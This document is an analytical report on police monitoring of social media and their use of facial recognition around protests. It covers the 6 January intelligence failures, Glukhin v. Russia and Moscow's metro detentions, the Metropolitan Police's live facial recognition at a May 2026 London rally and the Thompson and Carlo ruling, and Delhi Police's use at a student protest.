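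Real referrals also vary greatly in relevance. Between October 2020 and 5 January 2021, the FBI's counterterrorism division reviewed 73 referrals from Facebook about possible domestic terrorism. According to the FBI, only one concerned possible violence in Washington on 6 January. Some of the other 72 may have described dangers elsewhere, but an analyst preparing for that day would have had to read all 73 to find the relevant one, even though Facebook had already chosen which posts to send.

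Police can raise the base rate by narrowing the search before they use the software. Suppose that tips and earlier investigations reduce the million posts to 1,000, of which five are real plots. The original program would flag four or five of the real plots and about ten harmless posts, so nearly one alert in three would be real, a far higher share than even the best program in the table achieves. Analysts could check all the alerts in an afternoon. But the narrower search would miss the other five plots. How police choose the 1,000 posts also matters, because a search limited to one political movement would produce alerts only about that movement.

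### What language models can add

Alerts based on key terms, which the FBI relied on in 2020, cannot distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes it. The language models of 2025 and 2026 usually make this distinction and can also take account of sarcasm, slang and the rest of a conversation, so they should raise fewer false alarms.

It is hard to establish how well language models can separate real plots from angry talk. The 2026 studies of language models by Nemkova, by Wang and colleagues and by Tiwari and colleagues tested forecasts of conflicts and other events instead. Real plots are also too rare for a convincing test. If a model caught nine out of ten known plots, its true success rate could plausibly be between about 55% and nearly 100%.

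The DHS shifts that disagreed on 4 January could all understand the posts, but they didn't know whether the writers meant what they said. The collectors' experience suggests that better reading would not remove this limit, because a post often does not contain that information. A model might estimate intent better by examining everything a person has ever published, but police would then be compiling something close to the Portland dossiers on large numbers of people.

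Language models look more promising for work on documents that agencies already have. A model could compare the Capitol Police's successive assessments and flag that the warning about Congress had disappeared. It could also list the Parler emails that nobody had logged, or gather the scattered threats about one date on a single page. A person could check each of these results in minutes, and none would require police to watch more people. These results alone would not have been enough, because a supervisor can ignore a clear summary, just as the DHS supervisors left an approved report waiting.

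### Is more monitoring the answer?

The strongest argument for more monitoring is that events can move faster than people can read. The FBI's former deputy director described the number of tips and leads from social media as "off the charts", and the bureau's Washington staff considered their automatic alerts crucial. Police in England had to follow rumours in many towns at once with limited resources. HMICFRS's *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* recommends that forces prepare better for the risks of online content and give intelligence on disorder a higher priority.

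American officials also said the law had held them back. In March 2021 a senior FBI official told the Senate that monitoring public social media conversations was "not within our authorities". HSGAC calls this an exaggeration, because FBI rules allow agents to search public posts for an authorised purpose, though not solely to monitor speech that the First Amendment protects. The official's answer is also hard to reconcile with the FBI's use of Dataminr. The agencies could have given a much stronger warning without any new powers.

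The evidence from 6 January suggests that agencies needed to act on what they already knew more than they needed to collect more intelligence. They had the date, the place and explicit threats, and they had seen violence at two similar protests in the previous two months. DHS could have declared the certification a National Special Security Event, which would have brought more security and closer coordination between agencies, but did not. DOJ OIG is less critical of the FBI than the Senate committee is, and concludes that it prepared appropriately for its limited, supporting role. But that makes more monitoring look even less necessary, because if the police already had all the important intelligence, more of it would not have fixed their plan.

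The balance is less clear for the English riots. The police knew about earlier attacks on hotels, but not where the next crowd would gather. Quick searches of public posts could have helped them find out. Such searches would be easier to justify if they began after a specific trigger, covered calls to gather at particular places and ended when the danger had passed. Police could then protect a hotel or a mosque without keeping permanent files on everyone who had complained about immigration.

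Acting on warnings can also restrict protest. GAO found that the official who handled the permit for Trump's rally on 6 January had received none of the Park Police's seven threat reports, and suggested that permit officials might have responded differently if they had seen them. Refusing the permit would have punished thousands of people for threats others had made. Stronger barriers and more officers at the Capitol would have protected Congress without stopping the rally.

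## The Moscow metro protester and the European Court's ruling

Police who search social media for threats can also use it to find peaceful protesters. In August 2019 a Moscow police unit came across pictures of Nikolay Glukhin protesting on the metro with a cardboard figure, and officers arrested him a week after the protest. He complained to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled in his favour in *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023).

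### From a cardboard figure to a fine

The life-size figure showed Konstantin Kotov, an activist whom the authorities had arrested on 12 August and charged with repeatedly breaking the rules on public events. It held a banner objecting that he faced up to five years in prison for peaceful protests. Glukhin travelled with the figure on the metro on 23 August.

By the next day, the anti-extremism unit of the metro police had found photographs and a video of Glukhin on a public Telegram channel, none of which gave his name. By 26 August the unit had established who he was and where he lived. Its report attributed this to "operational-search activities" without explaining what they were. On the morning of 30 August officers went to his home while he was out, and about an hour later they arrested him at a metro station. According to Glukhin, they told him that the metro's facial recognition cameras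 had identified him.

Glukhin's offence was failing to notify the authorities of his protest. Russian law lets one person demonstrate without notice unless the demonstrator uses a "quickly (de)assembled object". A Moscow court decided that the cardboard figure was such an object because it had a prop, and fined him the maximum of 20,000 roubles (about €283). When he appealed, a higher court said it made no difference whether the protest was peaceful. Three days after his arrest, the police unit was still requesting video from 22 more cameras.

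### Moscow's cameras

Moscow had equipped more than 3,000 cameras with live facial recognition by September 2017, and it installed facial recognition cameras in the metro the following spring. According to the judgment, all of the city's roughly 175,000 cameras had live facial recognition by September 2020, and the city had more than 220,000 cameras in 2022. *Surveillance of the population*, a report by the EU's asylum agency (EUAA), cites a lower figure from 2024, when about a third of some 230,000 cameras (about 77,000) were connected to a facial recognition system.

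The network includes cameras at the entrances to apartment blocks. According to RFE/RL's *В МВД России отчитались о задержании в московском метро 140 мигрантов* (2026), police can upload a photograph and trace where the person has been. Glukhin believed that police had used facial recognition on him twice, first in a retrospective search to identify him from images on Telegram, and then live to find him in the metro.

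### Proving what the police did not record

No police document in the case mentioned facial recognition. The European Court of Human Rights found nothing in Russian law that required police to record their use of it, or to show such a record to the person concerned. The Court asked the Russian government about Glukhin's allegations, and the government neither confirmed nor denied them.

The Court therefore relied on circumstantial evidence. Police had identified Glukhin, a stranger to them, in less than two days without explaining how, and the Russian courts had dismissed his questions about it. The Court also quoted a 2022 report by OVD-Info, a Russian group that monitors political repression, which described many protesters whom police had tracked down after a protest. The paperwork in those cases typically referred to operational-search activities or stated that an officer had "identified"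 someone in a video. For the arrest, the Court had Glukhin's account of what the officers said. The government had also defended its actions by citing a decree that requires metro cameras able to identify wanted people, which the Court treated as an implicit admission. The Court accepted that police had used facial recognition both to identify Glukhin and to arrest him.

The inference is stronger for the identification than for the arrest. Officers already knew Glukhin's address and had gone there an hour earlier, so they might have found him without a camera. Live recognition also needs a watchlist, and the government told the Court that his name was not on any list of wanted persons. OVD-Info's *The stalker state* (2023) reports that the authorities had originally said it was. But the government held all the evidence and declined to answer, so the Court could reasonably believe Glukhin.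 If the Court had required direct proof, any police force could have defeated such a claim by keeping no records.

In the commentary *Glukhin v. Russia*, Cocito (2024) counts the Court's willingness to infer that police used facial recognition, which helps applicants, among the ruling's strengths, but regrets that the Court did not consider how hidden use of the technology affects the right to a fair trial. The basis for such an inference is much weaker if police take two months to find someone or plausibly credit an informer.

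Most Russian defendants are in that position. According to Reuters' *Court cases that used Russian surveillance as evidence*, only a few of the cases it reviewed directly mention a facial recognition algorithm. Defendants appealed 153 of the convictions, and about 90% of those appeals failed.

Lawsuits over later detentions produced better evidence. In one case that OVD-Info describes, two officers testified that in August 2022 an operator of Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, had texted them that a woman on its list had just entered a station. She was on the list for taking part in a rally. In another, an officer received an alert at 19:44 about a man resembling someone on the list, and police detained the man on the platform at 19:46. When detainees asked whether they were on the lists, Moscow's transport department refused to tell them, arguing that the answer could reveal how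 the security system worked.

### Why the conviction breached Article 10

Article 10 of the European Convention protects freedom of expression. In its Article 10 ruling, the Court considered Glukhin's arrest and conviction but not facial recognition, so he would presumably have won this part of the case even if an officer had recognised him by chance.

The Court doubted that the law was precise enough, because it did not make clear which objects counted as "quickly (de)assembled". It did not have to settle this, because it found the arrest and fine were not necessary in a democratic society. Glukhin had disrupted nothing, and nobody claimed he had endangered anyone. The Russian courts had considered only the need to punish a breach of the rules, which under Article 10 is not a good enough reason to punish a peaceful protester who has done nothing else wrong.

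### Why facial recognition breached Article 8

Article 8 protects private life, which can include what people do in public, particularly when the authorities make a lasting record of it. The Court first considered whether Russian law provided a proper basis for what the police had done. The law on operational-search activities did not provide one, because it covered only crimes and Glukhin's offence was administrative. Other laws did allow police to collect evidence of such offences, but the Court had "strong doubts" about their quality. These laws let police process biometric data "in connection with the administration of justice", with no limit on the situations, the purposes or the people concerned. The government also did not point to any rules about who must authorise a search, how long police may keep the results or where people can complain. The Court held that any use of facial recognition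 requires detailed rules and strong safeguards, and that live use requires even more.

The Court then asked whether there was a "pressing social need" for the technology. Under this test, its usual one for necessity, it is not enough that a measure was useful to the police. More intrusive measures need stronger reasons. The Court considered facial recognition "particularly intrusive" and demanded the highest level of justification for live use. The data also revealed Glukhin's political opinions, which the Convention protects more strongly than most personal information.

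The Court weighed all this against the gravity of the offence, which was minor and not a crime. It added that using facial recognition to identify and arrest peaceful protesters could have a chilling effect. The seven judges unanimously found no pressing social need for the retrospective search, and still less for the live one. They awarded Glukhin €9,800 in damages and €6,400 in costs.

The Court did not explain why live facial recognition needs a stronger justification. The obvious reason is that it affects every passenger who walks past the camera, and millions of people use the Moscow metro. The ruling concerns only one passenger's data. Cocito criticises the Court for overlooking the effect on other passengers and for not analysing the two kinds of search separately.

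The Court's decision also did not depend on the system's accuracy. As far as anyone knows, the system identified Glukhin correctly. A more accurate algorithm would reduce wrongful stops but also make people like him easier to find.

### What the Court left open

The Court called the use of facial recognition against Glukhin, while he was exercising his freedom of expression, incompatible with the values of a democratic society. Campaigners can quote that broad sentence, but the Court said it was not deciding whether the technology can be justified in general. It also quoted but did not adopt a UN recommendation that governments never use facial recognition to identify peaceful participants in an assembly.

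The facts strongly favoured the protester, Glukhin, and the ruling leaves harder cases unresolved. For example, if 500 people blocked a bridge and one was filmed throwing a bottle at an officer, police might want to search for that person's face in a database. The Court stressed that Glukhin had committed no violence, so the bottle-thrower's violence would presumably help to justify the search. The Court also mentioned that Glukhin had not obstructed traffic, whereas the other 499 people would be obstructing it. The ruling does not establish whether that would be serious enough to justify searching for them too, or whether police could scan everyone leaving the bridge to find the bottle-thrower.

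In 2022 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, upheld retrospective facial recognition in criminal investigations and distinguished it from live scanning of public places. *Glukhin* concerned an administrative offence, so it does not clearly contradict that decision.

The French case appears in *Glukhin v. Russia* (Zalnieriute, 2023), a critical note whose author also co-wrote *Power and Protest*. Zalnieriute accuses the Court of "procedural fetishism", meaning that it concentrates on safeguards and avoids asking whether governments should have such power at all. The Court's approach implies that mass facial recognition would be acceptable with the right procedures. An English appeal court had also objected to police use of the technology because it lacked safeguards. Zalnieriute doubts that the European Court will be as strict with countries it considers less authoritarian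 than Russia, and points out that in an earlier case about mass surveillance in Britain, the Court accepted the practice and examined only the safeguards.

The criticism applies more to the Court's remarks about Russian law than to its final decision. The Court based its ruling on the triviality of the offence, which involved a cardboard figure, rather than on missing procedures, and authorisation would not have made the offence any more serious.

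That reasoning has a weakness, because governments decide which offences are serious. The Court noted that Russian law classified Glukhin's offence as administrative, but Kotov was facing prison under a criminal article for repeatedly doing much the same thing. A government could therefore try to justify facial recognition by making unauthorised protest a crime. The Article 10 part of the ruling is probably the better protection, since it limits the power to punish peaceful protest.

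### Detention before the protest

Russia ceased to be a party to the Convention in September 2022. The Court could still rule because the events took place before then, but Russia has refused to comply with such judgments, according to OVD-Info.

By then Moscow police were also using the cameras to stop people before they could protest. Reuters' *Face control* (2021) describes an early case from January 2021, when police detained the photo blogger Georgy Malets in the metro on his way to an anti-government rally. Reuters' *Facial recognition is helping Putin curb dissent with U.S. tech*, based on more than 2,000 court cases, found that the cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters, most of them in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, preventive detentions became routine.

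OVD-Info counted at least 141 preventive detentions in 2022. More than half took place on two public holidays, with 37 on Victory Day, 9 May, and 43 on Russia Day, 12 June, according to Reuters' *Preventive detentions using facial recognition in 2022*. Police told some of those detained in June that they were on a "Russia Day bulletin", as Novaya Gazeta Europe's *OVD-Info* (2022) reports, and released several without charge. The evidence that facial recognition was responsible comes largely from the police. Biometric Update's *Russia allegedly using facial recognition to preventatively detain protesters* notes that Reuters interviewed 29 people stopped by police in the metro, and that officers had indicated to all but one that biometrics had identified them.

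Pyotr Ivanov, a journalist crossing Moscow on his way home to St Petersburg, was among those detained on Russia Day. He told the International Press Institute, for its *Russia facial recognition software used to target journalists*, that he had no criminal record and had not been at any recent protest. The officers knew only that Sfera had flagged him, not why. They formally made the decision to detain him, but they had no way to judge whether it was justified.

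With OVD-Info's help, detainees had filed 18 lawsuits over preventive detentions by the end of 2022. As of August 2023, no court of first instance was known to have ruled such a detention illegal.

More recent reports show police using the cameras against a wider range of people. Police detained several mourners within days of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's funeral in March 2024, reportedly after identifying them from security cameras or online video. Human Rights Watch's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition to Hunt Down Draft Evaders* (2022) had already described police using the system against men avoiding mobilisation. The Moscow Times' *Moscow Using Facial Recognition to Detain Men Challenging Military Conscription* (2025) reports that by October 2025 police were also using it to detain men who were contesting their call-up through legal channels. A rights group said that police had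 detained a 19-year-old client in the metro and taken him to a conscription centre, where they were reportedly holding about 20 others in the same position. The Insider reports that he had gone to meet his girlfriend at a station, against the group's advice to avoid the metro.

Facial recognition also sometimes misidentifies people. In April 2026, St Petersburg police detained a rock singer whom the system had mistaken for a Ukrainian journalist, according to Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Facial Recognition System to Track Ukrainians Wanted for Arrest*. They discovered the error when they checked the singer's documents.

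The authorities defend the cameras as a way to fight crime. *Собянин сообщил о 30 тысячах задержанных благодаря системе распознавания лиц*, published by the state broadcaster's site Vesti.ru in August 2026, reports that Moscow's mayor credits facial recognition with finding more than 30,000 offenders. He says car thefts, robberies and burglaries have fallen at least tenfold, mainly thanks to the police, but that the police could not have managed in so large a city without the technology. Some of this benefit is probably real, but the total does not show how many of these people had committed crimes such as robbery and how many had protested.

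Later that month, police detained about 140 foreigners in the Moscow metro using what the interior ministry called the latest technology. RFE/RL reports that the ministry's footage shows officers checking face matches in an app. Those detained were on a register of migrants whom the state intends to expel. Foreigners who must share their location through a government phone app can end up on this register without being notified if the app sends no update for more than three days. The ministry called the operation a successful experiment and said it would repeat it regularly, including in other regions.

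## Live facial recognition at a London rally in 2026

*Glukhin* left open whether police may scan everyone on the way to a protest in order to find a few dangerous people. London's Metropolitan Police did something close to this on 16 May 2026, when it used live facial recognition near stations serving the Unite the Kingdom rally. Tommy Robinson, a far-right, anti-Islam campaigner whose real name is Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, organised the rally. A pro-Palestinian march elsewhere in central London that day marked the Nakba, the displacement of Palestinians during the war of 1948–49.

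The police estimated that 60,000 people joined Robinson's march and between 15,000 and 20,000 joined the Nakba march. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) reported an operation involving around 4,000 officers and costing around £4.5 million. Officers kept the two crowds apart, and there were no serious clashes.

### The case for cameras at King's Cross

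The Metropolitan Police's *4,000 officers prepare for day of protest in central London* is the transcript of a briefing that Deputy Assistant Commissioner James Harman gave three days before the rally. Harman said the force had intelligence of a likely threat to public safety from some of those who might attend. His wording comes almost word for word from the force's policy, which requires such intelligence before officers may use live facial recognition at a public event. Harman did not describe the intelligence.

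The previous Unite the Kingdom march, in September 2025, makes the claim plausible. At least 110,000 people came, and the Metropolitan Police's *26 officers injured in disorder at central London protest* describes how some of them attacked the police. Harman said more than 50 suspects from that day were still unidentified. Cameras could have helped find them if their pictures were on the watchlist, but Harman did not say whether they were.

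The force kept the cameras away from both march routes and from the marchers' assembly and rally sites. Harman named only the borough of Camden as their location. Sylhet Mirror's *Forty-three arrests after enormous £4.5m police operation keeps rival protests apart* (2026) placed the cameras at Euston and King's Cross St Pancras, although the force's published record has only one entry for that day, at King's Cross. People could in principle join the march without passing a camera, but anyone relying on the briefing would have had to guess which stations to avoid.

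King's Cross may not have met the force's own rule on location. Under that rule, officers may scan within about 300 metres of an event's boundary, or as near as practicable to the nearest transport access points. Robinson's marchers assembled on Kingsway, which has its own Underground station, Holborn, about 1.5 kilometres from King's Cross. The force could reply that King's Cross was the relevant access point because many marchers were arriving there from outside London. But that reading would allow police to scan passengers at almost any large station before a big demonstration.

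The watchlist was also much broader than the stated threat. It had 17,314 entries, nearly as many as the 17,550 for an ordinary deployment in a Croydon shopping street the day before. The policy allows a watchlist for an event to include people with terrorism convictions, suspects in serious crimes and anyone wanted by the courts, even if they have no connection with the event.

### Three alerts and three arrests

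The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) reports that cameras at King's Cross scanned an estimated 13,111 faces in four hours and 22 minutes. With the threshold at 0.64, the system produced three alerts, and officers made three arrests.

The columns for true and false alerts contain only zeros, although every alert must be one or the other. They also contain zeros for a deployment in Bromley on 29 September that had seven alerts, so someone most likely forgot to fill them in. The matches on 16 May were probably correct. According to V2 Radio's *Police share breakdown of 43 arrests made during two rival London protests*, the force said that the three people were wanted for failing to appear in court and had no link to either protest. The Metropolitan Police's *Further arrest following Saturday protests* adds that prosecutors had charged two people with missing court over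 earlier, unrelated offences.

The force credited facial recognition only with the three arrests for missing court, and its breakdown lists an arrest for grievous bodily harm separately. Some early reports made the cameras look more useful. Sylhet Mirror's *Tens of thousands descend on London for rival protests* (2026) described the cameras and, in the next sentence, the arrest near Euston of two men who were on their way to the rally and wanted on suspicion of causing grievous bodily harm in Birmingham. A reader could easily conclude that the cameras had found them.

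The cameras found three people whom the police were entitled to arrest, but none is known to have threatened the rally. The force's policy also allows it to use cameras to deter dangerous people from coming, and the record would not show anyone who stayed at home for that reason. Any such effect cannot be separated from the other differences between the two marches. In May, thousands of officers were on the streets, the government had barred 11 foreign nationals from entering the country, and fewer than half as many people came as in September.

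The record also does not suggest that the crowd at King's Cross contained unusually many wanted people. On an ordinary Wednesday in April, cameras there produced eight alerts from 26,343 faces, or about 3 per 10,000. On the day of the rally, the rate was 2.3 per 10,000, but there were only three alerts, too few for a firm comparison. Many of the faces scanned that day must also have belonged to people catching a train. Even if every face had belonged to a different marcher, the cameras would have captured only about a fifth of the march.

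### False alerts per face and per alert

The force used the same threshold at the Notting Hill Carnival, a Caribbean street festival, on 30 and 31 August. It scanned faces at four places each day, for about 71 hours in total. The table compares the combined figures for these eight deployments with those for the two at King's Cross.

| Deployment in 2026 | Faces (estimate) | Alerts | Arrests | False alerts | Share of faces | Share of alerts |
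|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| King's Cross, 15 April | 26,343 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 0.004% | 12.5% |
| King's Cross, 16 May | 13,111 | 3 | 3 | Not classified | – | – |
| Carnival, 30–31 August | 292,747 | 221 | 129 | 1 | 0.0003% | 0.5% |

The Carnival results are good by either measure. Officers confirmed 219 of the 221 alerts as true and could not confirm one other. They took no action after 76 alerts. Some of these may have been for people who were on the watchlist because of a court order and were obeying it.

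The two percentages differ so much because hardly anyone sets off an alert. At Carnival, there were about 1,300 faces for each alert. An officer who has just received an alert needs the larger percentage, because it shows how often alerts are wrong.

The force publishes false alerts only as a share of faces scanned, which gives a smaller figure than the share of alerts that were false, and it sometimes gets that figure wrong. In Uxbridge on 1 October, one of 12 alerts was false, or about 8%. As a share of the 12,308 faces scanned, that is 0.008%. The force recorded 0.00008%, apparently because someone forgot to convert a fraction into a percentage.

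If all three alerts at King's Cross were correct, that would be weak evidence of accuracy on its own, because a system whose alerts were wrong half the time would still get all three right one time in eight. The Carnival figures are much more convincing, but neither record shows how many wanted people the cameras missed.

### Was it the first use at a British protest?

Harman said that this was the first time "we", meaning the Metropolitan Police, would use live facial recognition in policing a protest. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* made the broader claim that police had used it at a protest for the first time. Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition technology used at London protest for the first time* (2026), a summary of a Reuters report, described the event similarly.

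British police had used live facial recognition near a protest before. In March 2018, South Wales Police scanned the faces of people near a protest outside an arms fair in Cardiff. Ed Bridges, one of the protesters, sued the force over that deployment and an earlier one in a shopping street.

Even the narrower claim depends on what counts as policing a protest. The Metropolitan Police announced it would use live facial recognition at the King's coronation in 2023, where a republican group planned to demonstrate. Silkie Carlo, the director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, had been active in a republican group and stayed away because of the cameras. The force treated the coronation as an event at which some people protested. Its record puts the King's Cross deployment in the same category as Carnival and several football matches, so the entry does not show that a protest was involved.

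Bridges lost his case in 2019 but won on appeal in 2020. The Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police's rules left individual officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to put the cameras. One category was simply people the police wanted intelligence about. The judges also considered it crucial that the system almost immediately deleted the data of anyone who did not match.

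On proportionality, the Court of Appeal sided with the police. It considered the effect on Bridges's privacy negligible and held that this effect carried no more weight because other people were affected in the same way. That reasoning suits a shopping street better than a march. If cameras discouraged one person in 50 from joining a march of 60,000, 1,200 people would miss the chance to take part, and the march would also be smaller. Under the force's current policy, which is stricter on this point, a deployment is less likely to be proportionate the more people it affects.

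### Shaun Thompson's stop

Three and a half weeks before the rally, the High Court ruled on that policy in *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026). The court dismissed a claim by Carlo and by Shaun Thompson, a Black Londoner who volunteers with a group that tries to keep young people out of crime.

On 23 February 2024 Thompson walked past a camera near London Bridge, and police stopped him because the system matched him with his brother. A court had issued a warrant for the brother, who was accused of causing grievous bodily harm to Thompson.

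The officers correctly doubted that Thompson was the man they were looking for, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he showed them a picture of his passport on his phone and they checked what the police computer held about his brother. British police often point out that an officer reviews every alert, but that review did not protect Thompson from being questioned and threatened with arrest.

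The threshold at the time was 0.6, and the force has since raised it to 0.64. This should reduce false alerts, though the system is still likely to mistake close relatives for each other. Thompson accepted a settlement over the stop, so the court did not rule on whether the police had treated him lawfully. He and Carlo went on to challenge the policy the force adopted in September 2024, after the stop.

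### Why the challenge failed

Thompson and Carlo relied on the European Convention's rights to private life, expression and assembly (Articles 8, 10 and 11). Under all three, they argued only that the policy failed the first part of the three-part test. They said it was too vague to count as law because officers could put cameras in almost any busy place.

Most of the argument was about "crime hotspots", small areas in the top quarter of their police district for crime or for how fast it is rising. Martin Utley, a professor of operational research, estimated for the claimants that the police could place cameras in hotspots or on routes to them across 85% of London. After the force objected that this included gardens and the Thames, he counted only roads and paths, which gave 62%. The force's estimate for the usable parts of hotspots was 7.6%.

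The judges refused to admit Utley's evidence, reasoning that the size of the area a rule covers does not determine whether the rule is clear. They asked whether the policy left decisions about deployment to an officer's whim, and concluded that it did not. The policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots, in certain security operations, or where there is specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be present. Each purpose has its own rules about the watchlist and the location. A senior officer must also decide that the deployment is proportionate, and refuse it if a less intrusive method would work. For a protest, that officer must consider whether the cameras might deter people from attending.

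This is a reasonable answer to the claimants' argument, but it leaves the use of live facial recognition at protests largely untested. The claimants' barrister accepted that the technology could be lawful and did not criticise its use at public events where the police have intelligence of a threat, the category the force relied on at King's Cross. The claimants also did not argue that the policy or any deployment was disproportionate, whereas the decision in *Glukhin* depended on whether using the technology was necessary.

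The Equality and Human Rights Commission, a public body that intervened in the case, said police need a stronger justification to use the technology at protests. The judges replied that this might be important but was not the question before them.

Someone the police scanned on the way to the May rally could bring a stronger case. The force would presumably have to describe its intelligence in some form, and the court would have to weigh that intelligence against the scanning of about 13,000 people.

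Carlo said that she and Thompson planned to appeal, according to Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy*. Big Brother Watch asked for donations towards the cost in *Facial recognition fight is NOT over* (2026). There appears to have been no appeal ruling by early December 2026.

### What the police and campaigners say

The police defend live facial recognition mainly by citing its results. In the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*, the commissioner, Mark Rowley, credits the technology with more than 2,100 arrests since the start of 2024, about a quarter of them for violence against women and girls. He says the cameras scanned more than three million faces in 2025 and produced 12 false alerts, none of which led to an arrest.

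These are substantial benefits. Statewatch counts only 44 arrests in London in the first four months of 2026, but the force's record lists 112 in January alone. Mistakes do affect some people who are not arrested. Officers approached the person in eight of the 12 false alerts between January and 10 October 2025. Most of the arrests came from shopping streets and stations on ordinary days, so they are evidence for using the cameras there. The evidence for using them at protests consists of three people who had missed court.

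Rowley also said after the ruling that the question was no longer whether police should use the technology, but the judges had said expressly that they were not concerned with the technology's merits.

Campaigners object to police scanning people on the basis of where they are going. Big Brother Watch (2026) argued before the rally that "a biometric identity check cannot become a prerequisite for free speech". It said that the cameras would put many people off and that police could already detain anyone who was violent. Calling the check a prerequisite is somewhat overstated, because the cameras were not on the route and marchers could arrive another way. The point about existing powers is a fair challenge, because the force's own policy requires officers to consider less intrusive methods. Police could reply that an arrest after an attack comes too late for the victim, but the cameras can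 help prevent an attack only if police already know who the likely attackers are and have put them on the list.

After the September 2025 rally, Rowley said that the force had not used live facial recognition at any protest. Briefly's *Met chief reveals why facial recognition was not used at Tommy Robinson* quotes him as being "cautious on using it on protests as opposed to events" because of concerns about free speech. Eight months later, the force used it in policing the next rally in the series.

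### Did the police treat political groups differently?

Rowley was responding to a charge of double standards. Jaffer reported in *Met Police boss explains decision to not use facial recognition* that the force had used live facial recognition at Carnival in August 2025 but not at Robinson's rally a few weeks later. In May 2026 the force faced the opposite complaint. GB News pointed out in the headline of *Met Police to deploy facial recognition at Tommy Robinson rally* (2026) that the force would not use it at the pro-Palestinian protest.

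The police had a sensible reason to treat the two marches differently. Harman described violence against officers at the previous Unite the Kingdom march, while for the pro-Palestinian marches he mainly described hate crime, support for terrorist organisations and routes that passed near synagogues. Cameras that match faces to a watchlist are of little use against a marcher who may shout or carry something illegal.

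The arrests do not settle the matter. The police linked 20 to Robinson's march, or about three per 10,000 people, and 12 to the much smaller Nakba march, or six to eight per 10,000. But several of the Nakba march arrests were for breaking police conditions or keeping a face covering on, which is little evidence of violence. The police also had to choose before they knew how many arrests there would be.

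Outsiders cannot check the intelligence. The policy tells officers to consider whether a deployment would particularly affect one group, such as people who share a political opinion. The force could make its choices easier to trust by publishing in advance what kind of past violence justifies cameras and applying that standard to every march.

### Face coverings

Marchers can wear masks to avoid facial recognition, but police may be able to order them to take the masks off. For 16 May, the force gave its officers this power under section 60AA of the Criminal Justice and Public Order Act 1994. It applies when an officer reasonably believes someone is wearing something wholly or mainly to hide their identity, and refusing to remove it is an offence. Police made three arrests for such refusals, all at the Nakba march, where the force had not announced any live facial recognition.

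The bill that became the Crime and Policing Act 2026 proposed making it an offence to conceal one's identity in an area that police have designated because of a protest, with exceptions for health, religion and work. Under such a rule, a masked protester would commit an offence even without refusing an order to remove the mask.

Where no such power is in force, people may cover their faces, but Carlo told the High Court that she had seen officers stop people for doing so at several deployments. She said one officer accepted that it was legal but called it "suspicious activity". The judges did not admit this evidence, because it concerned how officers applied the policy, not whether the policy was lawful. If officers do behave this way, avoiding the camera can lead to the identity check that the person wanted to avoid.

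### Facial recognition on officers' phones

In November 2026 the Metropolitan Police announced a trial of handheld facial recognition. Big Brother Watch (2026) says the trial involves 100 officers, who can scan people without their consent, and Privacy International (2026) says it will last six months. London Assembly's *Mayor forced to reveal handheld live facial recognition trial* (2026) reports that the mayor of London first confirmed the plan in February, after questions from Zoë Garbett, a Green politician.

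CaraComp's *Facial recognition* (2026), an article by a company that sells facial recognition software, says officers compare the photograph they take with about one million custody pictures. They must explain why they are taking the photograph but do not need permission. Police take custody pictures of people they arrest, so the collection can include people who were never convicted.

Handheld searches affect far fewer people than a camera that scans a whole crowd, and the officer needs some reason to choose a particular person. But they use a collection of pictures almost 60 times as large as the King's Cross watchlist, which makes a chance resemblance more likely. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the force's live system at a threshold of 0.6, one person in 6,000 caused a false alert against a list of 10,000. If errors keep growing in proportion to the list, the rate would be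 about one in 60 against a million pictures. The real rate could be much lower, because an officer can take a clear picture from close up and the force can set a higher threshold.

For protesters, the main difference is that officers can carry a phone into the middle of a march, whereas on 16 May the force kept its cameras off the march routes. If officers used phones this way, keeping fixed cameras at a distance would protect protesters' anonymity much less.

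### Waiting for Parliament

The Home Office has consulted on a new law for police facial recognition, but as of early December 2026, Parliament does not appear to have passed one. The police rely instead on their general common-law powers, data protection law, a code of practice on surveillance cameras and their own policies.

SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026) reports that the Metropolitan Police planned to mount live facial recognition cameras on lampposts and similar structures in Soho and the West End by the end of 2026. A six-month pilot in Croydon had scanned more than 470,000 people and led to 173 arrests. Big Brother Watch asked the force to wait for Parliament to legislate, while Rowley has urged ministers not to over-regulate.

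The West End cameras matter for protests because marches often go through the area, as the Nakba march did in May when it went along Piccadilly. Under the force's policy, officers should consider the effect on those taking part when a demonstration may pass through a crime hotspot where cameras are already running. The High Court declined to speculate about what permanent cameras might lead to.

A new law could require police to switch off live facial recognition cameras during a march, or limit a protest watchlist to people suspected of planning violence there. The force could also adopt these rules immediately in its own policy. But the commissioner can change that policy without a vote in Parliament, as he did in September 2024, and could later relax any protections it contains.

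## Facial recognition at Delhi's protest site

Delhi Police acquired facial recognition to trace missing children. In July 2026 they used it on the crowd at a student protest, and the Supreme Court later let them open a criminal case against 2,873 people they said the technology had identified there. At least 25 of those people were in prison at the time of the protest.

### From missing children to riots

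*Police camera 'caught' murder, rape accused at Jantar Mantar protest*, a Civilsdaily article for candidates in India's civil service exams, says the facial recognition system was originally meant for finding missing children. By 2022 the police described a wider purpose, saying in reply to a freedom of information request that they generally limited the system to missing persons, dead bodies and "heinous" cases, the Indian term for the gravest crimes, according to *Writ Petition Under Article 32 of the Constitution of India* (Rahim, 2026). In the petition, A. A. Rahim, an opposition MP, asks the Supreme Court to stop police using the system at peaceful protests.

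The police had already used the system after riots in northeast Delhi in February 2020, when fighting between Hindus and Muslims killed more than 50 people. The home minister, Amit Shah, told parliament the next month that police had identified more than 1,100 people with facial recognition. That figure includes everyone the police believed they had recognised, whether or not a court had convicted them.

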